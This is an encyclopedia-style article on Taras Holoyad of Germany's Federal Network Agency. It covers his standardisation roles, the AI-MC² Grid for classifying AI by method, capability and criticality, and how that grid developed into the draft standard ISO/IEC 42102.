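# Taras Holoyad, engineer and AI standardisation expert at Germany's Federal Network Agency

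## Career and roles in standardisation

Taras Holoyad is an electrical engineer who works on artificial intelligence standards at the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) in Mainz, Germany's regulator for electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. Technical standards set out common terms, tests or design rules agreed by companies, researchers, authorities and other interested parties. They are usually voluntary, but in the European Union a manufacturer that follows certain standards is presumed to meet the matching parts of the law. With three co-authors, Holoyad wrote the AI-MC² Grid, a 2021 scheme for describing AI applications by method, capability and potential for damage. According to a biography, he is also project leader of ISO/IEC 42102, a draft international standard on a closely related subject.

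The public record of his career is sparse, consisting mainly of two short biographies, some slide decks, joint publications and entries in conference programmes.

### From electrical machines to AI

According to his profile on the OECD website, the fuller of the two biographies, Holoyad took an M.Sc. in electrical engineering at the Technical University of Braunschweig and then worked in the automotive industry on the calculation of electrical machines (motors and generators). He later moved to the standardisation of information and communications technology. When the profile was written, he was concentrating on AI at the Federal Network Agency and also studying for a degree in sustainable urban transformation at Nordhausen.

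The other biography gives the same account and adds that his industry job was designing electrical machines for road vehicles. It appears on the Portobello Bookshop's sales page for *Blöde Mütze!*, a German paperback by a Thomas Schmid. The text below the title introduces a computer scientist of that name, together with Holoyad and Wolfgang Hildesheim of IBM. All three co-authored the AI-MC² Grid, so the shop has probably attached the author notes from one of their own books to a namesake's title. This is no reason to doubt the notes, but their date and publisher are missing.

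Neither biography names his employer in the car industry, mentions a thesis, or gives a year for his degree, his industry job or his move to the agency. One known date is 2 August 2021, when a German AI journal published the peer-reviewed paper *The AI Methods, Capabilities and Criticality Grid* (Schmid, Hildesheim and colleagues, 2021) online, ahead of its November issue.

Holoyad's OECD profile reports that he worked in industrial engineering before standardisation. Neither the profile nor the bookshop's page records a doctorate, a university post or a job in an AI laboratory. The profile lists machine learning and knowledge representation (writing down facts and rules so that a program can draw conclusions from them) as his current research interests. The bookshop's page credits the expertise of Schmid, the academic of the three, with shaping the scientific concept behind the grid.

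His slides give firmer dates for his job at the agency. Holoyad's *AI Standardisation* (2023), a deck from January 2023, has "BMWK" after his name, the abbreviation then in use for the federal economics ministry, but the address beside it is the agency's. Neither biography mentions a post at the ministry, and one unexplained label is not enough to infer one. Holoyad's *SR on AI* (2023), from June, has "BNetzA, Germany", which uses the agency's own abbreviation, and Holoyad's *European standardisation synergy* (2023), from September, has "Federal Network Agency". He was still at the agency in 2026, when ETSI (2026) listed him as a speaker from there in the programme for its AI and Data Conference.

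### How the standards bodies fit together

DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, and DKE, its sister body for electrical and information technologies, share the work on AI standards in Germany and run a joint committee, NA 043-01-42 GA. According to *AI standardisation*, an undated page on the Bundesnetzagentur's website, this committee mirrors two larger ones, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 at European level and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 at international level. German experts agree on a national position in the joint committee, then present it in the larger committees alongside those of other countries.

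The entry for ISO/IEC 42102 in DIN's project register, DIN's *Information technology*, lists the chain of bodies involved: a German working group on foundational standards and conformity, then JTC 21, then a working group of SC 42. The planned German edition is numbered DIN EN ISO/IEC 42102, with each prefix standing for a level that has adopted the text. The Vienna Agreement connects the international and European levels by allowing ISO and CEN to develop one text together instead of writing two. BSI, the British standards body, posted the proposal to bring this project to Europe under that agreement as *NWIP Taxonomy AI system methods and capabilities*.

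ETSI and ITU stand outside this chain. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, doesn't need national mirror committees because organisations join it directly. It has over 900 members from more than 60 countries, according to an ETSI flyer. ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In his January 2023 slides, Holoyad listed ITU as working on AI for health, autonomous networks, natural disasters and digital agriculture; SC 42 on testing, trustworthiness and foundational standards; and a dozen ETSI groups on subjects ranging from network management to the security of AI. Much of that work is telecommunications, which helps to explain why a telecoms regulator was involved.

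Most of what these bodies write has no special legal effect, but harmonised standards do, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, relies on them heavily. The method comes from older EU product law. Legislators set out what a product must achieve and leave out the technical detail. The European Commission then formally asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to supply that detail, their committees draft it by consensus, and the Commission lists the finished text as a harmonised standard. Manufacturers do not have to follow the standard, but if their product meets it, courts and inspectors start by assuming that the product also meets the law, a rule called the presumption of conformity.

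The Commission sent its first standardisation request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The request covers ten fields, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben (2024), pointed out in a talk that the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements a given standard covers. A company that followed a harmonised standard on logging could presume that its record-keeping was in order, but would still have to show by other means that its training data were good enough. An international standard adopted in Europe with an "EN" prefix carries the presumption only if the Commission lists it. The AI Act also gives authorities a separate procedure for systems that comply but turn out to be dangerous.

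### Why a regulator takes part

The agency says it sends people to these committees to balance interests and help the German players reach a common understanding, and that it has taken part from the beginning. It also has a practical reason, because the presumption of conformity applies before market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, and the agency is now Germany's main such authority for AI. If a harmonised standard is vague about what counts as adequate testing, the agency's own inspectors will have to work with it. A seat on the committee lets the agency object while the text can still be changed, but decisions there need consensus and a regulator has no veto.

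Germany's law implementing the AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), is dated 22 July 2026. It appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 28 July and took effect the next day, when the Federal Network Agency announced its new powers in a press release (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The agency is the market surveillance authority for the AI Act unless the law says otherwise, as well as Germany's single point of contact and central complaints office. It houses a centre that advises the other authorities and coordinates their work, and it must run at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where companies can develop and test AI systems under supervision.

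"Wherever the law does not say otherwise" leaves out a good deal:

- The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI directly tied to the financial business of the firms it oversees.
- Existing product authorities keep AI in goods they already watch, such as medical devices.
- State authorities deal with AI that the states' own public bodies use, and with AI in journalism and advertising by media services.
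- For high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and democratic processes, the law creates an independent chamber inside the agency. Its three members are the agency's president and vice presidents, and it may not take instructions from anyone. Where a state's public bodies use such systems, the state authorities remain in charge.

The provision closest to Holoyad's work is § 12, number 6, which requires the agency to contribute its expertise, in particular by working on technical AI standards in national and international committees. Holoyad had been doing this kind of work for years before it became a statutory task. The law places the task under the promotion of innovation, separate from the rules on surveillance. Work on harmonised standards for the cybersecurity of AI falls instead to the authority responsible for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act or, until Germany designates one,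 to the Federal Office for Information Security.

It is unclear whether the agency has enough staff for this work. Robert Kilian, a board member of the German AI industry association, raised the issue in a written comment for a Bundestag hearing in March 2026, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian, 2026). The draft law planned 43 posts at the agency, about 33 of them for specialist tasks, while Spain's AI supervisor had around 55 staff for a somewhat narrower job. Kilian argued that parallel work in many committees needs dedicated experts, and he could not see that the plans allowed for any. He represents companies that want quick answers from the regulator, and his figures for the agency come from the draft law. Still, the range of bodies in which Holoyad alone appears gives some idea of the workload.

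None of this makes Holoyad an enforcement official. Both biographies place him in standardisation.

### His roles, body by body

Standards work involves several distinct roles. A participant attends and comments, while a delegate speaks for a national body in a European or international committee. A project leader guides one document through drafting, comments and votes but cannot decide its content alone. A vice chair helps run a whole committee. The roles described below are those that the sources support for Holoyad.

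| Body | Role | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| DIN/DKE | Participant in discussions on requirements for AI | OECD, undated |
| ISO/IEC | Participant in the same kind of discussions | OECD, undated |
| ISO/IEC | Project leader of ISO/IEC 42102 | The Portobello Bookshop, undated |
| ITU | Participant | OECD, undated |
| ETSI | Participant | OECD, undated |
| ETSI TC MTS (committee on testing methods) | Vice chair | The Portobello Bookshop, undated |
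| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | No stated role; he reported on its work | Holoyad, September 2023 |
| OECD Expert Group on AI Compute | Member, as a government representative | OECD, undated |

The OECD profile is vague about the first few entries. It describes him as "involved" in discussions at these organisations but names no committees, so it doesn't establish that he sat on the joint DIN/DKE committee. It also doesn't state when he joined the expert group on the computing power that AI needs, or what he did there. The profile is probably the older of the two biographies. It doesn't mention the two more senior roles, and it describes him as still working with people from research and industry on a taxonomy of the damage that AI applications could do. This sounds like the 2021 grid or work that immediately followed it.

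Those two roles come from the author notes on the bookshop's page. The notes give the title of ISO/IEC 42102 as a "taxonomy" of AI methods and capabilities, but the draft on which national bodies have since been commenting has a new ISO title, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities*. The notes were therefore probably written before the change, and "project leader" describes his position at that time.

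The author notes give no term for Holoyad's vice chairmanship, so he may hold the office now or may have held it under Philip Makedonski. Makedonski chaired the committee until January 2026, according to *Philip Makedonski re-elected as Chair of ETSI TC MTS*, published by his research group at Göttingen, the Software Engineering for Distributed Systems Group. The ETSI flyer lists Marija Jankovic as chair and Jürgen Grossmann as head of the committee's AI group. Its contacts do not include vice chairs, so Holoyad's absence is little evidence either way.

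None of these sources calls Holoyad a delegate to JTC 21, and the bookshop's page uses the word for Hildesheim, not for him. Holoyad knew the committee's work well. In September 2023 he went through its work programme field by field at an ETSI meeting, noting where standards were missing. But a member of the German mirror committee could have done that, as could an attentive colleague at ETSI, which was then working with JTC 21 on cybersecurity.

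## Classifying AI by method, capability and criticality

Standards committees and regulators have to describe AI systems before they can set requirements for them, and in 2021 they lacked an agreed way to do it. Companies were selling image recognition, machine translation and automated chat as ready-made cloud services, and business analysts had counted more than 1,000 AI start-ups in the US market by 2018. The European Commission had just proposed the AI Act. Schmid and colleagues designed the AI-MC² Grid so that buyers comparing products, developers looking for components to reuse, investors, and authorities checking compliance could all use the same description.

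The grid has three axes. The method is the technique a system uses, the capability is what it can do, and the criticality is the damage it could cause. Methods and capabilities form a matrix, and each application in it also gets a criticality level. The distinction between methods and capabilities comes from a position paper by the EU's AI expert group, and the criticality levels come from a 2019 report by the German government's Data Ethics Commission. The grid combines the two and adds detailed lists of methods and capabilities.

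### The three axes

Textbooks often divide AI methods into symbolic ones, which apply explicit rules to stored facts, and sub-symbolic ones such as neural networks, which derive patterns from data. Schmid and colleagues thought this left too much out, since many search and planning techniques mix the two. They used four families instead:

- Problem solving, optimisation, planning and decision making. These programs search for a sequence of steps towards a goal, as a route planner does, or for the best result regardless of the steps.
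- Knowledge representation and reasoning. These programs store facts in a formal structure and draw conclusions from them, by strict logic or, where the facts are uncertain, with tools such as Bayesian probability.
- Machine learning. These programs derive general rules from individual cases. The training examples may come with the right answers (supervised learning) or without them (unsupervised learning), or the program may only find out whether it reached its goal (reinforcement learning).
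- Hybrid learning. These programs combine techniques from the other families, for instance by using an evolutionary algorithm to set the weights of a neural network.

Some methods fit in more than one family. For these, the authors followed either the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig or the category for which the method's inventors first proposed it. They called the list a snapshot and expected to add to it.

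The capability axis is based on human abilities. In the 1950s the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom and others classified what students learn into cognitive, affective and psychomotor domains. Schmid and colleagues turned these into "process and understand", "sense" and "act", then added "communicate". "Sense" matches the affective domain only loosely, because educators use that domain mainly for feelings and attitudes.

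"Sense" is based on the human senses, including internal ones such as balance. "Process and understand" uses a later revision of Bloom's work, which combines four kinds of knowledge (factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive, meaning knowledge about one's own thinking) with six levels of difficulty to give 24 capabilities. "Act" includes software transactions as well as robot movements. "Communicate" depends on how many parties take part and whether feedback flows between them.

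Criticality combines the likelihood of damage with its extent. The damage may be to life, health, privacy or equal treatment, and the 2021 paper also mentions economic harm, such as a country's dependence on a single AI provider. Criticality also depends on human supervision, because a system that only assists a person has less scope to do damage than one that decides alone. The five levels are listed below, with the paper's examples and oversight for each.

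| Level | Potential for damage | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Purchase recommendations; spotting anomalies in factory production | A check for correctness, but no special regulation |
| 2 | Some | Dynamic pricing that is not personalised; automatic settlement of claims | Transparency duties and audits for misconduct, for example by comparing inputs with outputs |
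| 3 | Regular or significant | Automated credit allocation; fully automated logistics | Also approval procedures, public audits and third-party controls |
| 4 | Significant (higher than level 3) | Medical diagnosis; autonomous driving | Also publication of algorithms and parameters, an interface for direct influence on the system, and third-party certification |
| 5 | Unacceptable | Autonomous weapons; real-time biometric identification in public | A partial or complete ban |

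The English wording makes levels 3 and 4 harder to distinguish because both contain the word "significant". In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, a 2023 review of ways to classify AI systems, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues translate level 4 as "serious" potential for harm. They also describe the level 4 interface more exactly, as a live connection that lets supervisory institutions monitor the system continuously.

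### Traffic signs and insurance claims

The first of the two case studies in the 2021 paper is software that reads traffic signs from camera images. It needs one capability, image understanding, which belongs to "sense". Its main method is a convolutional neural network, a type of machine learning suited to images. Its criticality depends on the vehicle. In a garbage truck the software might only assist the driver, while in a self-driving car it helps to control speed and direction. Schmid and colleagues put the self-driving car at level 4. They don't give the truck a level, though they say it carries less risk and needs different regulation. They add that sign recognition could fall anywhere from level 1 to level 5, but they don't name a use that would deserve a ban.

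The truck and the car occupy the same place on the two technical axes, so a regulator cannot use those axes to judge which is more dangerous. The axes can still help in choosing a test. A neural network depends heavily on its training data, and the paper suggests checking it against a public collection of German traffic signs.

The second case study, the automated settlement of insurance claims, covers almost the whole capability axis. The system must recognise damage in photographs, gather information from text, evaluate the case and make the payment. An advanced version also writes to or talks with the customer. Each step is graded separately. For a dented fender, case evaluation and payment reach level 3 because they settle the claim, while the other steps are at level 2.

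The technical axes are more useful here. Image analysis usually relies on learning algorithms, but an insurer can build case evaluation from explicit rules, machine learning or both. Because an auditor can read rules but has to test a neural network from the outside, a decision maker could set different audit requirements for the two methods when a level 3 step could use either.

The grades are inconsistent. The paper's list of levels gives automatic claims settlement as an example of level 2, but the case study puts the two decisive steps at level 3, even for damage as ordinary as a dented fender. Splitting the system into steps explains why the steps have different grades, but not why the whole system should rank below its most critical parts. The paper gives no rule for combining the grades.

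An obvious rule would be to let the highest grade count. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a certification scheme for machine learning with four levels inspired by the same Data Ethics Commission report, sets a system's level by its highest potential impact on any dimension. Applying the same rule to processing steps would put the fender system at level 3. The level 2 entry may just be a rough illustration, or it may refer to a milder form of settlement. The difference would matter to an insurer because level 3 brings approval procedures and third-party controls that level 2 does not.

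The authors also say that the risk can reach level 5 for a nuclear power plant. By their definition, software at that level should be partly or wholly banned. But a wrong payout to a nuclear operator, however expensive, doesn't cause a nuclear accident. The grade seems to reflect the danger of the insured plant more than the damage the claims software could do.

### Comparison with the AI Act

The AI Act also grades AI by risk, and people usually describe it as having four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. The grid's own examples only partly support matching level 5 with the prohibitions, levels 3 and 4 with high risk, level 2 with transparency duties, and level 1 with everything else.

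| Application | Grid level | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase recommendations | 1 | Normally no specific duties |
| Settling a car insurance claim | 2 or 3 | Not on the high-risk list |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | 3 | High-risk |
| Medical diagnosis | 4 | High-risk if medical device law requires an outside assessment |
| Self-driving cars | 4 | Left mostly to vehicle approval law |
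| Real-time biometric identification in public | 5 | Prohibited for law enforcement, with exceptions |
| Autonomous weapons | 5 | Outside the Act, which excludes purely military systems |

Level 2 matches the Act least closely. The Act's transparency duties apply mainly to chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content, and to systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. Dynamic pricing and claims settlement don't fall under them as such, although a claims chatbot has to tell customers it is a machine. At the higher levels, the Data Ethics Commission's model is often stricter than the Act. It calls for third-party controls from level 3, while the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems, including credit scoring, assess their own conformity. The Act also doesn't require companies to publish their algorithms and parameters, as level 4 would.

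A user of the grid grades a system by judging how likely and how severe the damage would be, whereas a company under the Act mostly checks whether its product or intended use is on a list. Checking a list is more predictable, but a dangerous use that the legislators did not foresee stays off the list until someone amends it.

Dividing a system into steps also causes problems in the law. A system for a listed use can avoid the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. In the grid, gathering information similarly gets a lower grade than deciding a claim. The exemption also makes it important to define where a system begins and ends. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), written before the final text of the Act, found it unclear which boundary to use when deciding whether AI is a safety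 component. One example was predictive maintenance, where the AI is often not part of the machine it monitors.

A system's place on the method axis no longer helps to decide whether it counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI partly by a list of techniques, which Mökander and colleagues quote: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. The final Act has no such list.

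### How other researchers have judged it

Mökander and colleagues divide AI classifications into switches, ladders and matrices. A switch separates AI from non-AI systems. A ladder ranks systems by risk, and their main example is the Data Ethics Commission's five levels. A matrix describes systems along several dimensions. For example, a framework the OECD published in 2022 uses context, data, model and task. Mökander and colleagues judge each type by whether it suits its purpose, whether people without expert knowledge can use it, and whether it stays valid as technology changes.

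They do not discuss the AI-MC² Grid, but it is plainly a matrix with a ladder as its third axis, so their assessments of both types apply to it. The ladder does well on purpose and stability because it doesn't depend on any technology. However, assessing risk in advance is costly and uncertain, and they warn that managers and developers may prefer to grade their own projects low to avoid extra scrutiny. A matrix gives the fullest picture, but it takes time to fill in, its dimensions influence each other, and its categories can become outdated.

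By this reasoning, the criticality axis should remain useful for longer than the list of methods. But Mökander and colleagues were asking how an organisation decides which systems its AI rules should cover. For that purpose, the effort of classifying systems by method and capability may outweigh the benefit. Those two technical axes are more useful to a buyer comparing products or an engineer looking for a component.

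Heymann, Huang and colleagues (2026) are more directly critical in *AI systems in the energy sector*. They describe a three-dimensional framework made up of a detailed taxonomy of algorithms, the criticality of tasks, and capabilities "in terms of human senses". This is very probably the grid, since the description fits and an earlier paper by Heymann and others on the same subject cites the grid. They call the choice of capabilities "highly arbitrary", because there is no accepted way to tell which algorithm has which capability.

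The traffic sign example supports them. Schmid and colleagues classify sign recognition under "sense" and say that it needs no capability to understand. But their version of Bloom's scheme lists recognising and classifying among the basic capabilities for conceptual knowledge, which belong to "process and understand". Two careful people could therefore classify the same software differently, and neither case study includes a test of whether independent assessors agree.

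Heymann and colleagues nevertheless name the framework as one of four earlier attempts they built on. Their own method replaces open-ended judgements with yes-or-no questions about matters such as privacy, bias and explainability, weights the answers, and ranks the systems by score. They tried it on six AI systems used in electricity transmission. When they varied the weights at random, two of the six had a chance, below 20%, of moving by one rank. The ranking is therefore fairly stable for a given set of answers, but two assessors might still answer the questions differently. They based the structure of their criteria on the OECD framework, which they consider the most comprehensive available.

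Wider academic use looks modest. The German Informatics Society's digital library lists eleven works that cite the 2021 paper, based on open citation data that may be incomplete. Judging by their titles, most are about other subjects, such as polymer membranes, portfolio management and AI in newspaper offices, and probably cite the grid as background.

Schmid, who co-wrote the classification, uses it as a design tool in *A Systematic and Efficient Approach to the Design of Modular Hybrid AI*, with a voice assistant as the example. The designer first lists the capabilities the assistant needs, here hearing, classifying and speaking, and makes each a module. The designer then chooses a method for each module, such as supervised learning for hearing, and finally sets the order of the modules and what passes between them. In this case, the first module takes in speech and passes text to the second,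 which passes text to the third, which outputs speech. This is a toy example on paper, and Schmid doesn't compare the result with a system designed in another way.

The procedure suits systems made of separate parts. Schmid acknowledged that systems using a single technique still dominated AI, even for tasks as complex as generating text or images. A large language model fits the grid less well, because one trained network can summarise, translate, classify and converse. The same method would appear in many capability cells, and nobody could give the model a useful criticality level without knowing its intended use.

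### The books of 2023 and 2026

The scheme grew considerably after 2021 and was renamed AI=MC². According to Schmid, the taxonomy now takes up more than 30 pages in the accompanying book, *Künstliche Intelligenz managen und verstehen* (Hildesheim, Holoyad and Schmid, 2023). DIN's publishing house published the 312-page German guide for decision-makers, developers and regulators.

The academic publisher Springer released an English version, *Managing and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (Holoyad, Hildesheim and Schmid, 2026), in June 2026. Its longer subtitle includes the phrases "from classical to generative AI" and "in the age of the EU AI Act". The Act was still a proposal when the German book appeared, so the English version could cover the adopted law. It has one chapter on the Act and another that works through the conformity assessment of an AI-based medical device.

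*Managing and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* has 22 chapters, six of them on the taxonomy. One of the six covers "AI characteristics of regulatory relevance", which suggests that the third axis now includes more than the original five levels. One chapter on generative AI covers foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks, and another covers how intellectual property experts use generative AI. A third is about Luminous, a language model from the German company Aleph Alpha. Luminous was already available when the German edition came out, so some of the material on generative AI may not be new.

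The book also proposes an "AI Label", a transparency seal that would show a product's place in the taxonomy, and applies it to projects such as a customer service assistant and the processing of text and images with generative AI. In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, had already proposed an ethics label modelled on the energy efficiency label. Neither label has legal force under the AI Act, which requires the general European CE mark on high-risk systems. Uncertainties in the taxonomy would also affect the AI Label, since a claims system could be marked 2 or 3 depending on how its maker treated the steps.

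### Who contributed what

The 2021 paper lists four authors in the order Schmid, Hildesheim, Holoyad and Kinga Schumacher. Schumacher is not an author of either book. The order of names is a poor guide to each author's contribution, and for the 2026 book it varies by source. A bookseller lists Holoyad first, while Lancaster University Leipzig's *LU lecturer Thomas Schmid publishes new book* (2026) names Schmid, the university's own lecturer, as lead author.

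The only specific credit is in the author notes on The Portobello Bookshop's page, which credit Schmid with the scientific concept. Holoyad's OECD profile mentions a taxonomy of damage, which might point to the criticality axis, but the levels on that axis came from the Data Ethics Commission.

Holoyad's role is clearer in the scheme's later history. He is the only person named on the title slide of *Proposal for a Common Classification of AI Systems* (Holoyad, 2022), which the German committee contributed to its European counterpart. The full title mentions methods and capabilities, but not criticality.

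## From a German proposal to a draft international standard

The classification was in print before the 2021 paper. Its three-axis diagram appeared in November 2020 in DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey of existing AI standards and those Germany still wanted. Some 300 experts had worked on the roadmap for about a year in a joint project with the federal economics ministry. The four people who wrote the 2021 paper are all listed as contributors, Holoyad for the Federal Network Agency, but the list doesn't show who wrote which pages.

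### The German roadmap

Schmid and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the grid was central to this roadmap. That is a fair description of one chapter, on basic topics, which spends about fifteen pages on classification, including a large matrix for recording which methods developers often use to achieve which capabilities. DIN and DKE suggested that the matrix could support a labelling requirement for AI applications.

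The chapter also develops the traffic sign example further than the 2021 paper did. It puts the garbage truck at the lowest level of criticality, where the paper gave no level, and adds figures for recognition accuracy. In a test of 12 cars on a course with 40 speed limit signs, the best system recognised 95% of them and the worst 32.5%. DIN and DKE thought that autonomous driving would need 99.9%, while a system that only assists the driver would carry considerable liability risks below 80%. A tester would need the third axis to know which threshold to apply.

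The grid is much less prominent in the roadmap as a whole. DIN and DKE identified over 70 needs for standards and made five central recommendations, none of them for a standard on classification. The closest one is for a quick initial check of whether an AI system could endanger basic rights or democratic values, but the ethics chapter has its own criticality model for that. Even in the chapter on basic topics, the list of needs mentions the classification only in passing. DIN and DKE also wrote that the capability categories help to structure discussion, but cautioned that they are "not selective", which probably means they overlap.

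The second edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the phrase more support. Its summary describes the basic topics as "the central core of the Roadmap". But those topics include terminology and ethics as well as classifications, and this edition's six central recommendations don't mention classification either. It also came out more than a year after the paper.

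The second edition is important mainly for its revised tables. In 2020, "understanding" covered a loose collection of items such as memory, explanation and self-regulation. By 2022, DIN and DKE had replaced these with the four kinds of knowledge that the 2021 paper took from Bloom's scheme, divided the senses into external and internal, and renamed the first two families of methods "classical" and "symbolic" AI. The international draft of 2026 has nearly the same headings.

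### What Holoyad proposed in 2022

The slides with which Holoyad presented the German committee's contribution to JTC 21 date from 2022, when the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. He linked the classification to specific parts of the Commission's draft:

- Annex I, the list of AI techniques, where it would make descriptions of AI applications uniform.
- Article 11, on the technical documentation that a manufacturer must keep.
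- Article 13, on transparency towards the organisations that use a system.
- Article 60, on an EU database of AI systems.

He also offered it as a basis for labels, for conformity assessment by manufacturers and outside bodies, for market surveillance, and for more detailed requirements at each level of risk. If every manufacturer described its products using the same list of methods and capabilities, an authority that found a fault in one product could look for others built the same way. The first of the four uses disappeared when legislators dropped the list of techniques from the final Act. The duties on documentation and transparency remained, as did the database, now under Article 71.

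Holoyad limited the approach to AI systems "not created to harm humans", and gave monitoring, sorting and killing as examples of such harm. The diagram in the same slides still has a top class for unacceptable risk, but the exclusion seems to remove the autonomous weapons that the 2021 paper had put there, and perhaps biometric identification too. The wording is also loose, since credit scoring sorts people and a fall detector in a care home monitors them. He presumably meant to exclude systems whose makers intend harm. The scheme would still cover systems that cause harm by accident, for which testing and documentation are most useful.

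The slides also gave criticality a smaller role, although the diagram still had three dimensions. Holoyad presented risk as an "example of use" of the classification, with "externally identified" risk classes, meaning that a legislator or another outside body would set the level and the person describing the system would only record it.

### The stages of ISO/IEC 42102

The proposal went to a European committee, but the formal project began at the international level. The project has the same subject, nearly the same title and the same person in charge, so it very probably grew out of the German work.

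ISO and IEC registered the project on 23 August 2023 as *Taxonomy of AI system methods and capabilities*. Registration means that enough national bodies have agreed to the work for it to start. Experts in a working group then write and revise the text. DIN lists SC 42's group on foundational standards as the working group for this project.

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the committee met in Versailles in October 2024 and supported a nine-month extension for ISO/IEC 42102, which moved the publication date to 30 April 2027. The United Kingdom objected, for reasons not recorded in the resolution. At the same meeting the committee re-appointed "Taras Hoyland (Germany)", evidently a misspelling of Holoyad, as the standard's project editor. The bookshop's author notes also mention this role but give no date for it.

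According to DIN, the European project followed on 28 October 2024 and the project for a German edition on 3 December. From then on, members of the European and international committees could comment and vote on the same text.

A committee draft is the first version that the national bodies in SC 42 formally comment on. The working group answers their comments and revises the text until the committee agrees it is ready for a wider vote. The comment period for this draft closed on 14 November 2025. By then, the project had become ISO/IEC's *Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities*.

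The text became a Draft International Standard on 13 April 2026. At this stage, all national members of ISO and IEC can vote, and the public can comment through their national body. DIN held its enquiry on the European version from 12 June to 12 August 2026 and took comments on the international version until 7 September.

The result of the vote is unclear because ISO/IEC still list the draft at stage 40.20, the start of a 12-week ballot. A ballot that opened in June should have closed in September, so the entry is probably out of date. Under the ISO and IEC rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If it passes but needs technical changes, the members vote again, yes or no, on a final draft. The European version has its own formal vote, which CEN's *Framework for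 characterizing AI system methods and capabilities* (2026) lists as the step after the enquiry.

### What a project leader can decide

SC 42 calls its project leaders "project editors". In that role, Holoyad can propose a structure, write text, suggest answers to comments and look for wording that opposing sides will accept. This gives him real influence, especially over matters that nobody else feels strongly about. But the rules require a project leader to act internationally and set aside the national point of view, so his role is not to defend the German proposal.

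The Versailles resolutions show how many decisions the committee makes itself. SC 42 extended the deadline for ISO/IEC 42102, changed the scope of two other standards and the title of a third, and appointed the editors. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, as the British objection shows, but the committee must try to resolve sustained opposition on important points. A project leader cannot simply overrule a national body. The finished draft doesn't show which changes Holoyad wanted, which he accepted and which he argued against.

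### What changed between 2021 and 2026

The table of contents in DIN's *Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities* (2026) shows how closely the draft follows the grid.

| | 2021 grid | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Problem solving, optimisation, planning and decision making; knowledge representation and reasoning; machine learning; hybrid learning | Conventional AI; symbolic AI; machine learning; hybrid AI |
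| Capabilities | Sense; process and understand; act; communicate | Processing of sensory stimuli, knowledge, action control and communication; emergent behaviour |
| Criticality | Five levels | No heading |

Most of the method families have changed more in name than in content. Conventional AI still covers search, optimisation, planning and decision-making. Machine learning now includes self-supervised learning, in which a program creates its own training tasks from raw data. Developers train large language models this way, for instance by hiding the next word of a text and having the model predict it.

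Emergent behaviour is the main addition. The term usually refers to abilities that arise from a system as a whole and that nobody built in separately. DIN lists eleven kinds, including creativity, explanation, diagnosis, multimodality (handling text, images and sound together) and generative behaviour. Four of the eleven have counterparts among the conventional methods: optimisation, decision-making, search with problem solving, and planning with plan recognition. This overlap is reasonable because a language model can produce a plan without containing a planning algorithm. But "planning" may then describe either how a system works or what it can do, and assessors will have to distinguish the two. Heymann and colleagues had already called the assignment of capabilities to algorithms arbitrary, and the overlap makes their objection harder to answer.

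The English title changed between October 2024 and November 2025. The new scope uses the phrase "framework of descriptors", meaning a set of terms that people can combine, whereas a taxonomy sorts things into classes. The new wording suits systems that belong in many categories at once. The German title still contains "Taxonomie", so the concept of the document may not have changed completely.

Criticality gradually became less prominent. It was an axis in 2020 and 2021 and an example of use in 2022. The proposal for the European project, posted by BSI, still listed it among many uses of the taxonomy, which would show a system's technical composition "while outlining the context-dependent criticality levels". By 2026 it had no heading, though the text may still mention it, perhaps in the clause on using the framework with other standards.

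ISO, DIN and BSI give no reason for this in their descriptions of the project, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely is that criticality depends on how people use a system, while the standard describes what the system is made of. Holoyad's slides were already moving in that direction. The AI Act may also have played a part, because five levels from a German commission would have competed with the EU's own legal categories in Europe and had no standing elsewhere. SC 42 was also already writing a separate standard on AI risk management in 2020, so the subject could be covered there.

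The draft's two axes can no longer distinguish the garbage truck from the self-driving car. Anyone who needs to know how dangerous a system is will have to consult the law or a separate risk assessment.

### A football robot and a language model

The draft's worked example is a humanoid robot that plays football. Another clause explains how to divide an AI system into components that each perform a task, an approach that suits the robot well. The table below uses the draft's headings, but its entries are illustrative and don't come from the draft.

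| Task | Possible method | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the ball | Supervised learning | Processing external stimuli |
| Noticing that it is about to fall | Probabilistic reasoning | Processing internal stimuli |
| Choosing between a pass and a shot | Planning | Procedural knowledge |
| Kicking | Reinforcement learning | Physical action |
| Coordinating with team-mates | Rule-based reasoning | Communication with feedback |

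An engineer can use this to decide how to check each part. The ball detector needs test images in different lighting, while an expert can inspect the coordination rules directly. If a rival team's robot had learned when to pass by trial and error, the third row would be different, and its passing decisions would need a different kind of test. But a knee-high robot and one as heavy as an adult could have identical descriptions, although only the heavier one could seriously injure a player.

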